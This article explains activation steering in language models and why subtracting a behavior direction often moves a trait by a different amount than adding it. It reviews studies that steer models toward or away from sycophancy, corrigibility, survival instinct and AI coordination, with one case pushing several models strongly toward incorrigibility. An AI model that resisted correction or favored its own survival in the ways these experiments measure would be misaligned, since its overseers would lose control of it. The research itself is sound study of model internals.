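# Asymmetry between adding and subtracting behavior directions in language models

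## How a behavior direction is found, added and subtracted

A behavior direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations that is associated with a trait of its output, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, or the expression of an emotion. In activation steering, researchers add this vector to the activations while the model generates text, which usually strengthens the trait, or subtract it, which usually weakens the trait. Although the two operations differ only in sign, subtraction often weakens a trait by less than addition strengthens it. Sometimes it weakens the trait by more, and sometimes it produces a different kind of text.

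People who subtract a direction to suppress a trait cannot predict the amount of suppression from the effect of adding the direction. Researchers who subtract a direction to test what it does can mistake a weak response for evidence that the model does not use it.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The steering literature relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts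 the vector into one number, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

Since everything enters the stream by addition, an outside vector can enter the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that it then persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints of neurons and attention heads that do this by writing out the negative of what they read. A vector added at a middle layer affects the output by two routes. It stays in the sum to the end, and it changes the input to the later layers, which then write something different. The readout is the whole path from the point of intervention to the output probabilities, and most of it is nonlinear.

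### From examples to a direction

The simplest way to find a behavior direction is to compare a model's activations on two prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the words "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added this difference to the residual stream, the model continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

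A single pair also picks up whatever else distinguishes the two prompts, so most later work averages over many examples:

v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

The difference-of-means method subtracts the model's mean activation on examples without the behavior from its mean activation on examples with it. The examples without the behavior form the contrast set, which may show the opposite of the behavior or merely lack it.

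In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their examples from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that displays the behavior and one that displays its opposite. They wrote out each question twice, once with each answer's letter after it, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. Because the question is identical within a pair, most of what it contributes cancels in the subtraction. But if "A" always marked the sycophantic answer, v would partly be a direction for the letter A. To avoid this, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomized the letters when they repeated the procedure on 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

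Other groups start from free text. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions to a model under five system prompts that induce a trait and five neutral ones, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed from each vector the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

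Which set comes first in the subtraction is a convention. Swap them and v becomes −v, and what was addition is now subtraction.

### The edit

Steering replaces the activation h with

h' = h + c v

where c is the coefficient. A positive c adds the direction and a negative c subtracts it. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy direction at c = 2, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model calls this a great idea; at c = −2 it declines to recommend the diet.

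The edit is made at a chosen layer and set of token positions. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in that model. They edit every position after the user's prompt. Tan and colleagues edit only the last token, while Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, usually edit every position of the prompt.

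Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because some papers give them as multiples of the raw v and others as fractions of the typical length of an activation. Sofroniew and colleagues use fractions, so their strength of 0.1 means a shift one tenth as long as the average activation at that layer. Within one experiment, though, h + c v and h − c v are always the same distance from h, in opposite directions. Any asymmetry has to come from where h was before the shift or from what happens to the two shifted activations afterwards.

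A toy example makes this concrete. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along v. The component of an activation is how far it extends along u, which is its dot product with u. Suppose:

- the component is 8 when the behavior is present and 2 when it is absent;
- the rest of the activation, at right angles to u, is the same in both cases and has length 10.

Then v = 6u, a vector of length 6. By Pythagoras the whole activation has length √(8² + 10²) ≈ 12.8 with the behavior and √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2 without it. Adding v once to an activation at 2 moves it to 8, exactly where the examples of the behavior lie. Subtracting v once from an activation at 8 moves it to 2, where the contrast set lies. But subtracting v from an activation that is already at 2 moves it to −4, and neither set of examples has its mean anywhere near there. (Directional ablation, which sets the component to zero, would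 take both activations to 0.)

### Gain and loss

To compare the signs one needs a behavior score S(c), some measure of how much of the behavior the model shows at coefficient c. It can be the probability of the answer that matches the behavior, a rating by a second model, or a count. S(0) is the baseline. Then

gain from addition = S(c) − S(0)

loss from subtraction = S(0) − S(−c)

with c positive in both. If the score is linear in c, so that S(c) = S(0) + bc, both come to bc. Say a judge rates a trait from 0 to 100, the baseline is 40, and each unit of the coefficient is worth 15 points. At c = 1 the score is 55 and at c = −1 it is 25, so the gain and the loss are both 15.

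Real scores are seldom linear over a wide range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer, that the probability of the target concept climbs an S-shaped curve as the coefficient grows, and in real language models they found mostly that shape. It helps to have a description that works for any curve. Every response splits into an odd part, which flips when the sign of c flips, and an even part, which does not:

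odd part: O(c) = [S(c) − S(−c)] / 2

even part: E(c) = [S(c) + S(−c)] / 2 − S(0)

The gain is O + E and the loss is O − E, so the gap between them is 2E. The linear example above is purely odd, with O(1) = 15 and E(1) = 0. The even part is zero for any linear response, but also for an S-curve whose midpoint is at c = 0, so gain and loss can be equal even when the response is not linear.

Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a natural example of an even response. A perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, so a small push either way along v raises the cross-entropy. In their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived that the increase for small c is ½Vc², where V is a variance that depends on the direction and the data. If V is 0.2, then c = 0.5 and c = −0.5 both raise the cross-entropy by 0.025, so the odd part is zero. The "gain" from adding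 is 0.025 and the "loss" from subtracting is −0.025, because subtraction also raises the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U-shape near c = 0 on ordinary web text in every real model they tried.

Most behavior scores mix the two parts. Panickssery and colleagues scored Llama 2 13B Chat on seven behaviors at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, as the average probability of the answer that matches the behavior. Three of the seven, without a system prompt, split up as follows:

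| Behavior | S(−1) | S(0) | S(1) | Gain | Loss | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The gain is four times the loss for survival instinct, but for refusal the loss is nearly three times the gain. Adding and subtracting the direction both lowered sycophancy, so the even part of that effect is larger than the odd part. However, each figure is an average over only 50 questions, so a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence. All of these figures are probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the gaps would be different on another scale.

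The standard summary of a steering experiment leaves out the even part. Tan and colleagues measured the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope the steerability. They preferred the logit difference to the probability because it is likely to be closer to linear in the activations. But the even part has the same value at c and −c, so it cancels out of the slope when the coefficients are symmetric around zero. With three points at −1, 0 and 1, the slope equals the odd part. Survival instinct and refusal would then have slopes of 0.175 and 0.15 and seem about equally steerable, although they are lopsided in opposite directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses this slope to measure steering success.

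S(c) is also an average over inputs. Tan and colleagues found datasets in which steering shifted the model's behavior the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. A small loss can therefore mean that subtraction has little effect on any input, or that it has large but opposing effects on many of them.

### What "asymmetry" can mean

Papers use the word for three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

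Unequal strength means that adding a direction raises the behavior score by a different amount than subtracting it lowers the score, so measuring it requires doing both at the same coefficient. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), for instance, subtracted a direction for the habit of verifying an answer from several perspectives, and the habit's frequency fell from 13 to 9 occurrences per response. Testing for asymmetry would also require adding the direction at the same strength and counting again. *Representation Without Control* (2026) both added and subtracted a direction meant to separate realized outcomes from paper ones in prompts about wagers. Addition raised the share of prompts that the model labeled "realized" from 0.140 to 0.198, and subtraction lowered it to 0.120. The gain of 0.058 is almost three times the loss of 0.020, but both are small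 shifts in a labeling habit, and the model's accuracy on the labels stayed close to chance throughout, so the result is weak evidence about the concept.

Unequal damage is an asymmetry in a different score, the quality of the text. Izawa and colleagues steered two models along six persona directions, including sycophancy and humor, and had a judge model rate the answers' coherence. Coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Subtraction did less damage than addition for all six traits in both models. If the cross-entropy result above carries over to coherence, this inequality should fade as the coefficient shrinks, because both signs do the same damage close to c = 0.

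Subtracting a direction can change the output in other ways even when the behavior score responds symmetrically. Sofroniew and colleagues found that subtracting the "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic but also harsher. Someone who tracked only the sycophancy score would miss the harshness. In one test prompt, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model disagrees politely and suggests ways to test the belief. With "loving" subtracted at a strength of 0.1, it disagrees more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted at the same strength, it swears, says the user is having a mental breakdown, and demands in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

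## How far each sign moves the behavior

Panickssery and colleagues found early evidence that adding a direction usually has a stronger effect than subtracting it. They tested seven behaviors in Llama 2 chat models in two ways. The first was the multiple-choice test of the 13-billion-parameter model described in the previous section. In the second, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote free answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated how much of the behavior they showed. The scale was nominally 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1, so GPT-4 must have given lower scores too. Both tests used 50 prompts per behavior and steered at layer 13. The directions all had the same length, so within one model a coefficient of 1 changes the activations by the same amount for every behavior.

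AI coordination is willingness to cooperate with other AI systems, corrigibility is accepting changes developers want to make to the model, and myopic reward is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Each cell gives the scores for coefficients of −1, 0 and 1.

| Behavior | Multiple choice, 13B | Gain | Loss | Free answers, 7B | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
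| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 | 1.88 | 0.52 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 | 2.73 | 1.45 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
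| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the gain is larger than the loss for all seven behaviors except refusal and sycophancy. The gain is about twice the loss for hallucination and corrigibility. The ratio is much higher for AI coordination, but it means little because the loss is only 0.02. Converting the averages to log-odds changes the sizes of these gaps but not which sign has the larger effect.

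In the free answers, addition also has the larger effect for five of the seven behaviors, but the five now include sycophancy instead of hallucination. Refusal hardly moves. Addition was stronger in both tests for AI coordination, corrigibility, myopic reward and survival instinct. Both the model and the type of test changed, so we can't tell from these tables which change made sycophancy respond normally in the second test.

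The strangest entry is AI coordination, where subtracting the direction raised the average rating from 0.26 to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues write in their summary that subtraction lowered the rated behavior in all seven categories, which does not fit this row. But the ratings for the 50 answers total 13 points before subtraction and 29 after, so two answers rated 8 could account for the whole rise.

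### Traits and social behavior

Later work on character traits mostly agrees that addition is stronger. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are behavior directions for traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and evil. As Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it, and the vector is the difference of means between the two sets of responses. Subtracting the vector therefore pushes toward answers from a model instructed to avoid the trait. Even so, Chen and colleagues observed that steering toward a trait is generally more effective than steering away from it, according to Sun and Zhang (2026) in *Persona Vectors in Games*.

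Sun and Zhang found the same thing when they built an altruism vector and had Qwen 2.5-7B play economic games. In the dictator game, the model has $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a coefficient of 3. Subtraction could have lowered the gift by at most $15, but it made the model only slightly more selfish at coefficients down to −2. Below −2, gifts rose again, as did offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the split.

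In the dictator game, subtracting the direction had a large effect on how the model talked about its decision but a small effect on the decision itself. The word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per response without steering and 1.5 times at −3, as the model began to justify its decisions by maximizing payoffs. At +3 it appeared 0.02 times. The word "kind" showed the reverse pattern, appearing 1.1 times per response at +3, 0.02 times without steering, and never at −3.

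Ratings by a judge model can overstate a change in behavior. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could pay reparations, the altruism rating tripled as the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, but the payment rose by only half. Sun and Zhang also made a forgiveness vector. Adding it raised the forgiveness ratings in every game. Subtracting it had a strong effect in trust games and a minimal effect in games about choosing a partner, and it raised the ratings in some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

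These experiments don't show how the gap between the signs depends on the coefficient. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tests coefficients at small enough intervals to show this. It studies language models that play a human user, and its vector runs from assistant-like to user-like text. A judge rated user-likeness from 1 to 5 on the same 100 tasks at each coefficient. The baseline score was 1.53.

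| Coefficient | Score when adding | Score when subtracting | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 2.84 | 1.13 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 3.42 | 1.05 | 1.89 | 0.48 |

At a coefficient of 0.1, adding and subtracting the vector move the score by exactly the same amount, but at 0.3 addition moves it about four times as far. This is partly because the score can't go below 1, so subtraction can lower it by at most 0.53 points, and at 0.3 it has nearly reached that limit. The effect of addition also accelerates: going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the score three times as much as going from 0 to 0.1. A test at a single coefficient could therefore show either perfect symmetry or a large asymmetry, depending on the coefficient.

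*PERSONA* (2026) reports a nearly linear response, which would mean that adding a personality trait vector raises the trait about as much as subtracting the same amount lowers it. The study varied the vectors' coefficients from −1 to 2 and measured the effect with the BFI-44, a standard personality questionnaire. According to Lambert, a straight line fits nine of the ten vectors with an R² above 0.94, meaning that it accounts for more than 94% of the variation in the scores.

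A close linear fit is weaker evidence for symmetry than it seems. Suppose adding one unit raises a score by 1 point and subtracting one unit lowers it by half a point. At coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the score would then change by −0.5, 0, 1 and 2, and a straight line fits those four points with an R² of 0.98. If subtraction had no effect, R² would still be 0.89. The effect of the tenth vector, for dependability, levels off, and *PERSONA* suggests that this is because the model's training already favors reliability.

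### Counts of reasoning steps and words

Some studies count how often a behavior occurs in the output instead of rating the output. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, subtracting a direction reduced verifications from 13 to 9 per response. The direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each of those directions stands for one concept. The study steered R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

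The number of verifications fell by about 30%, but the responses also became shorter, from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Verifications per 1,000 tokens fell by only 19%, from 0.93 to 0.75, so part of the drop came from the model writing less. Accuracy fell from 0.467 to 0.433, or one fewer correct answer on the competition's 30 problems.

For addition, the study instead had judge models compare the next 512 tokens with and without steering. In 76% of the AIME cases, they found more verification from several perspectives in the steered text. This win rate over 512 tokens cannot be compared with a count over a whole response.

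Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested both signs on R1-Qwen-7B, another small reasoning model. Each vector represents a mathematical concept and is the mean activation on texts about that concept minus the average over all the concepts. The model continued texts about one concept while Gangloff added or subtracted the vector of a broader concept that includes it, as topological spaces include metric spaces. Across twelve such pairs, Gangloff counted how often the model wrote the broader concept's name.

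Without steering, the name appeared 0.51 times per 100 words. Strengths here are fractions of the typical length of an activation:

- at 0.36, addition raised the frequency to 0.69 and subtraction lowered it to 0.43;
- at 0.55, addition raised it to 0.73 and subtraction lowered it to 0.33.

The gain is more than twice the loss at the lower strength (0.18 against 0.08 mentions per 100 words) and only slightly larger at the higher one (0.22 against 0.18). All these effects are small. A loss of 0.08 means about one fewer mention in every four 300-word completions.

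Two other measures from the same study also show a larger effect from subtraction. In the first, Gangloff ran each completion back through the unsteered model and recorded the component of the model's mean activation along the concept vector. At a strength of 0.36, subtraction lowered this component by 0.20 standard deviations, while addition raised it by only 0.05. In the larger R1-Qwen-32B, the figures were 0.29 and 0.20. In the second, a judge model chose which of two completions was more about the broader concept. It detected subtraction but not addition. However, the net score was −0.18 for subtraction and −0.11 for random directions, so most of the detected effect may have been general disturbance of the text.

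On the rereading measure, subtraction at strengths of 1.3 and above raised the component along the concept vector by 28 to 209 standard deviations instead of lowering it. The text at these strengths was incoherent, with stray punctuation, and the components along the vectors of other concepts rose too. A similar breakdown in the text could explain the rising gifts in the dictator game, since Sun and Zhang also saw the text deteriorate at large coefficients of either sign. They suggest instead that selfishness has its own direction and is not simply the negative of altruism.

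### Where subtraction is stronger

Two studies found opposite asymmetries for corrigibility. In Llama 2 13B, adding the direction raised corrigibility about twice as much as subtracting it lowered it. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) took its questions from the same Anthropic dataset, tried coefficients from −2 to 2 on several models, and found that steering moved them strongly toward incorrigibility but less toward corrigibility. The paper attributes this to all of these models being highly corrigible already without steering. Llama 2 13B started at 0.57, so it had room to move in both directions.

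After seeing this, the researchers relabeled the behavior as incorrigibility and used that as the positive direction for the rest of their experiments. With the new label, the same measurements count as a case where addition is stronger. Counts of how often addition is stronger are therefore less informative than they look, because people tend to name a direction after the trait they want to bring out, which is often one the model rarely shows.

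*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) found the reversal across eight personality functions from Jungian psychology, such as introverted thinking and extraverted intuition. It steered three models along a direction for each function. Most of the movement was below the baseline, and no function rose more than 10.8 points above it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most steerable of the three models, three functions had a total range of about 50 points, so drops must account for roughly 40 of those points.

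With other directions, the asymmetry depends on the input. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to carry out. They used many of these choices to estimate how much the model favors each task, then fitted a direction that predicts these preferences from the activations. They steered along this direction only on the tokens that describe one of the two tasks. Without steering, the model chooses a given task about half of the time, averaged over all pairs.

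When both tasks were harmless, subtraction could make the model avoid the steered task entirely, while addition made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. When one or both tasks were harmful, subtraction and addition had effects of nearly equal size. The total difference between subtraction and addition was about 0.5 for every type of pair, so in the earlier decomposition the odd part stayed at about 0.25 and only the even part changed with the type of task.

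Gilg and colleagues first estimated that subtraction was generally two to three times as strong as addition, but their sample contained mostly harmless pairs, and the estimate did not hold in a more balanced one. They suspect saturation, meaning that the model already values most ordinary tasks so highly that addition has little further effect. Consistent with this, addition became much more effective on harmless pairs when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, with the steered task winning more than 70% of the time.

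Both kinds of asymmetry appeared earlier in a single network that was not a language model. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top-right corner during training, and in new mazes the network sometimes went to that corner instead. For each maze, the researchers computed a "cheese vector", the activations with the cheese present minus the activations without it. They then examined 100 mazes at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

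Subtracting the cheese vector made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. This may be because subtracting the vector once at the starting square gives exactly the activations that the network has in the same maze without cheese. Adding it to the activations for a maze with cheese includes the difference made by the cheese a second time, and the result may not match any actual maze.

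Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing mazes whose reachable corner was at different heights. Adding this vector drew the network toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away, which surprised them. Trying other coefficients made no appreciable difference for either vector. Since both vectors act on the same layer of the same network, neither the network nor the sign alone can determine whether adding or subtracting has the stronger effect.

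### How rarely studies compare the signs

None of these studies were designed to compare addition with subtraction. The user-simulator sweep was run to check that the effect is smooth, and the corrigibility result appears in an appendix as the reason for changing a label. Other studies measure only one sign. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviors, far more than any of the experiments above, but it measures success by how strongly the output expresses the trait. It found no meaningful relationship between that score and the distance between the positive and negative examples in activation space, so the length of a raw difference vector is a poor predictor of even the effect of adding it.

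Some experiments test both signs but still can't be used to compare them. Izawa and colleagues added their persona directions under neutral system prompts and subtracted them under prompts that induce the trait. In the toy example from the previous section, this is like adding to a component of 2 and subtracting from a component of 8. The design is a sensible way to test whether subtraction can cancel a prompt, but the two signs start from different baselines. The same problem affects their finding that subtraction damaged coherence less than addition did.

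In their main experiment, Gilg and colleagues added the preference direction to one task while subtracting it from the other. The share of choices going to the task with the positive coefficient rose to about 99%. This measures the combined effect of both signs but can't separate them, because swapping the two tasks also swaps the signs, which makes the curve symmetric by construction. Steering only one task separated the effects and showed that subtraction caused most of the shift on harmless pairs.

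Addition has a stronger effect than subtraction in most of the experiments that report both signs on a named trait, but this pattern is tentative because there are so few direct comparisons. The experiments where addition is stronger include four of the seven Llama 2 behaviors in both tests, altruism in games, and user-likeness. The main exceptions are refusal on the multiple-choice questions, corrigibility in later models, the Jungian functions, preferences between harmless tasks, and the cheese vector. Several of these exceptions involve something the model already does most of the time. For example, Llama 2 13B gave the refusing answer a probability of 0.78 before any steering, and the maze network reached the cheese in 71% of the mazes where it had to choose.

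## Baseline rates, scoring scales and controls

The link between high baselines and strong subtraction could come from the score alone. A high baseline leaves the score more room to fall than to rise, so adding and subtracting a direction with equal strength can change the score by different amounts. It therefore makes sense to estimate how much of the asymmetry comes from the measurement before looking for a cause inside the model.

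### Floors and ceilings

If a model shows a behavior 5% of the time, subtraction can lower the rate by at most 5 percentage points, while addition can raise it by up to 95. Log-odds remove this limit because they have no minimum or maximum. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and −2.94 at 5%. If addition raises the log-odds by 2 and subtraction lowers them by 2, they become −0.94 and −4.94, or 28% and 0.7%. These equal changes in log-odds raise the rate by 23 points and lower it by 4.

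| Baseline | Log-odds + 2 | Log-odds − 2 | Gain (points) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% | 23 | 4 |
| 20% | 65% | 3% | 45 | 17 |
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 38 | 38 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 72% | 4 | 23 |

In general, the ratio depends on the baseline odds, o = p/(1 − p), and on the size d of the push:

gain / loss = (e^d + o) / (1 + o·e^d)

The ratio of gain to loss is close to 1 for small pushes. As the push size d grows, the ratio approaches 1/o, the room above the baseline divided by the room below it. Survival instinct in Llama 2 13B has a baseline of 0.35, so equal pushes could make the gain at most 1.9 times the loss, but the measured gain is four times the loss. Hallucination and corrigibility start slightly above 0.5, where equal pushes would make the loss larger than the gain, but their measured gains are about twice their losses.

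Ratings have floors too. Panickssery and colleagues also finetuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice questions, either toward each behavior or against it, before steering it and having GPT-4 rate its free answers. For myopic reward, the ratings were:

| Finetuning | Baseline | After subtraction | Loss | Loss as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the behavior | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 78% |
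| None | 1.65 | 0.20 | 1.45 | 88% |
| Toward the behavior | 3.50 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 89% |

The loss more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but subtraction removes most of the behavior in every row. Finetuning against survival instinct lowered its rating to 0.00, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction changed it after that, so testing only that model would make the two effects look perfectly symmetric.

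### Testing this on Llama 2 13B

The multiple-choice scores allow a rough test because they are probabilities. Panickssery and colleagues do not give log-odds, so the table below converts their averages over 50 questions. The researchers also repeated the multiple-choice test with system prompts that told the model to show the behavior or its opposite. The scores are for coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, and the gains and losses are in log-odds.

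| Behavior | No prompt: gain / loss | Encouraging prompt: scores | Gain / loss | Discouraging prompt: scores | Gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.82 / 0.12 | 0.28, 0.34, 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.43 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Corrigibility | 1.30 / 0.48 | 0.54, 0.79, 0.93 | 1.26 / 1.16 | 0.32, 0.53, 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.87 |
| Hallucination | 1.11 / 0.48 | 0.47, 0.52, 0.87 | 1.82 / 0.20 | 0.42, 0.47, 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.20 |
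| Myopic reward | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.48, 0.81, 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.53 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.08 |
| Survival instinct | 1.15 / 0.33 | 0.29, 0.52, 0.78 | 1.19 / 0.98 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.54 | 1.21 / −0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.13 / 0.29 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.63 | −0.18 / 0.43 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.57 | −0.12 / 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.55 / 1.02 | 0.82, 0.95, 0.92 | −0.50 / 1.43 | 0.41, 0.74, 0.83 | 0.54 / 1.41 |

Without a prompt, the asymmetry survives the conversion. Survival instinct still rises by 1.15 and falls by only 0.33.

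With the encouraging prompt, adding and subtracting the direction have roughly equal effects on corrigibility, myopic reward and survival instinct, but not on hallucination or AI coordination. The prompt raised the baselines of the first three behaviors by 0.17 to 0.32. It raised the AI coordination baseline by only 0.12 and didn't raise the hallucination baseline at all. For corrigibility and survival instinct, the effects evened out because subtraction reduced the behavior more, while the gain from addition hardly changed. Subtraction seems unable to remove much of a behavior unless the model already shows some of it.

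The scores after subtraction fit this reading. For survival instinct, they are 0.28, 0.29 and 0.28 under the three prompt conditions, although the baselines range from 0.26 to 0.52. For myopic reward, they are 0.44, 0.48 and 0.41, with baselines from 0.43 to 0.81. Subtraction cancels most of what the prompt added but lowers the scores no further, which leaves them well above zero. Converting the scores to log-odds can't correct for a floor as high as 0.28.

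Such a floor can come from averaging over questions. Suppose the matching answer has a probability of 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.05 on the other half, so the average is 0.52. If the log-odds of every question then shift by 2 in each direction, the average rises to 0.64 and falls to 0.47, a gain of 0.12 and a loss of 0.05. After converting the averages to log-odds, the gain is 0.49 and the loss is 0.20, which still looks lopsided although every question shifted equally in both directions. So neither the table nor the ratio check above can rule out floors on individual questions. Ruling them out would require the probabilities for each question.

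But the baseline can't be the whole explanation. Corrigibility starts at 0.57 without a prompt and at 0.53 with the discouraging one, yet the gain is larger in one case and the loss in the other. The prompts also change the activations to which the direction is added. Tan and colleagues found that a direction computed under one prompt tends to keep less of its effect under another when the two prompts lead to very different behavior, though the correlation was weak.

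The standard error of an average of 50 probabilities can be as large as 0.07, although comparisons between coefficients should be more precise because they use the same questions. The 1.26 and 1.16 for corrigibility are effectively tied, but noise is less likely to explain the difference between 1.82 and 0.20 for hallucination.

### What slopes and averages leave out

Tan and colleagues' score avoids the problem of averaging probabilities. If only two answers are possible, the difference between their logits is exactly the log-odds of the matching answer. Averaging this difference over questions therefore averages the log-odds, so shifting every question's log-odds up or down by the same amount raises or lowers the score by that amount.

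The slope they fit over their seven coefficients, however, doesn't show whether adding and subtracting have effects of different sizes, because any part of the response that is the same for both signs cancels out. If the logit difference rises by *a* per unit of coefficient when adding and falls by *b* per unit when subtracting, the fitted slope is (*a* + *b*)/2. A direction that raises the logit difference by 2 per unit when added and does nothing when subtracted therefore has the same steerability as one that raises it by 1 per unit when added and lowers it by 1 per unit when subtracted.

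The error of the fit could reveal the bend. In this example, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the points and the line is 0.52, about half the slope. Tan and colleagues plotted the same error for individual questions from 13 datasets and found that it often exceeds the slope. Some of this is inevitable because many questions have slopes near zero. They call the curves' not being fully linear a notable caveat, but still consider the slope a reasonable first approximation.

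*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* predicts the same slope from how well the two sets of examples separate in activation space. Its best predictor is the squared length of the difference vector divided by the total variance within the two sets, which correlates with the slope at 0.69 to 0.82 in six models. Swapping the two sets leaves this number unchanged, so it can't predict whether addition or subtraction will be stronger.

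Averages also hide questions on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. For datasets that are hard to steer, such as myopic reward, Tan and colleagues often found two clusters of questions, sometimes with a negative slope in one. Part of the variation comes from the answer format. For example, steering toward corrigibility works better when the corrigible answer is labeled B, even though the researchers balanced the answer letters when computing the direction.

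In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured the share of questions whose scores move the wrong way on 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun steered with a coefficient of 1 unless otherwise stated, so this share describes addition. The share for subtraction can be quite different, because a question whose score falls whether the direction is added or subtracted counts only toward the share for addition.

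Braun found that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions, and concluded that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. This could help explain why some directions have weak effects, but on its own it isn't a reason to expect adding a direction to work better than subtracting it, or the reverse.

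### An index of asymmetry

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, developed a measure that compares pushes in opposite directions on the log-odds scale. They vary prompts, not activations. In their main task, a model chooses which of two groups of people to save. They add a cue in favor of group A, such as "I personally would prefer to save" that group, and then the same cue in favor of group B. With s(A) and s(B) as the rise in the log-odds of the favored group, the index is

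[s(B) − s(A)] / [|s(A)| + |s(B)| + 0.01]

The index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that adding and subtracting the direction work equally well. The 0.01 keeps the index stable when both effects are close to zero.

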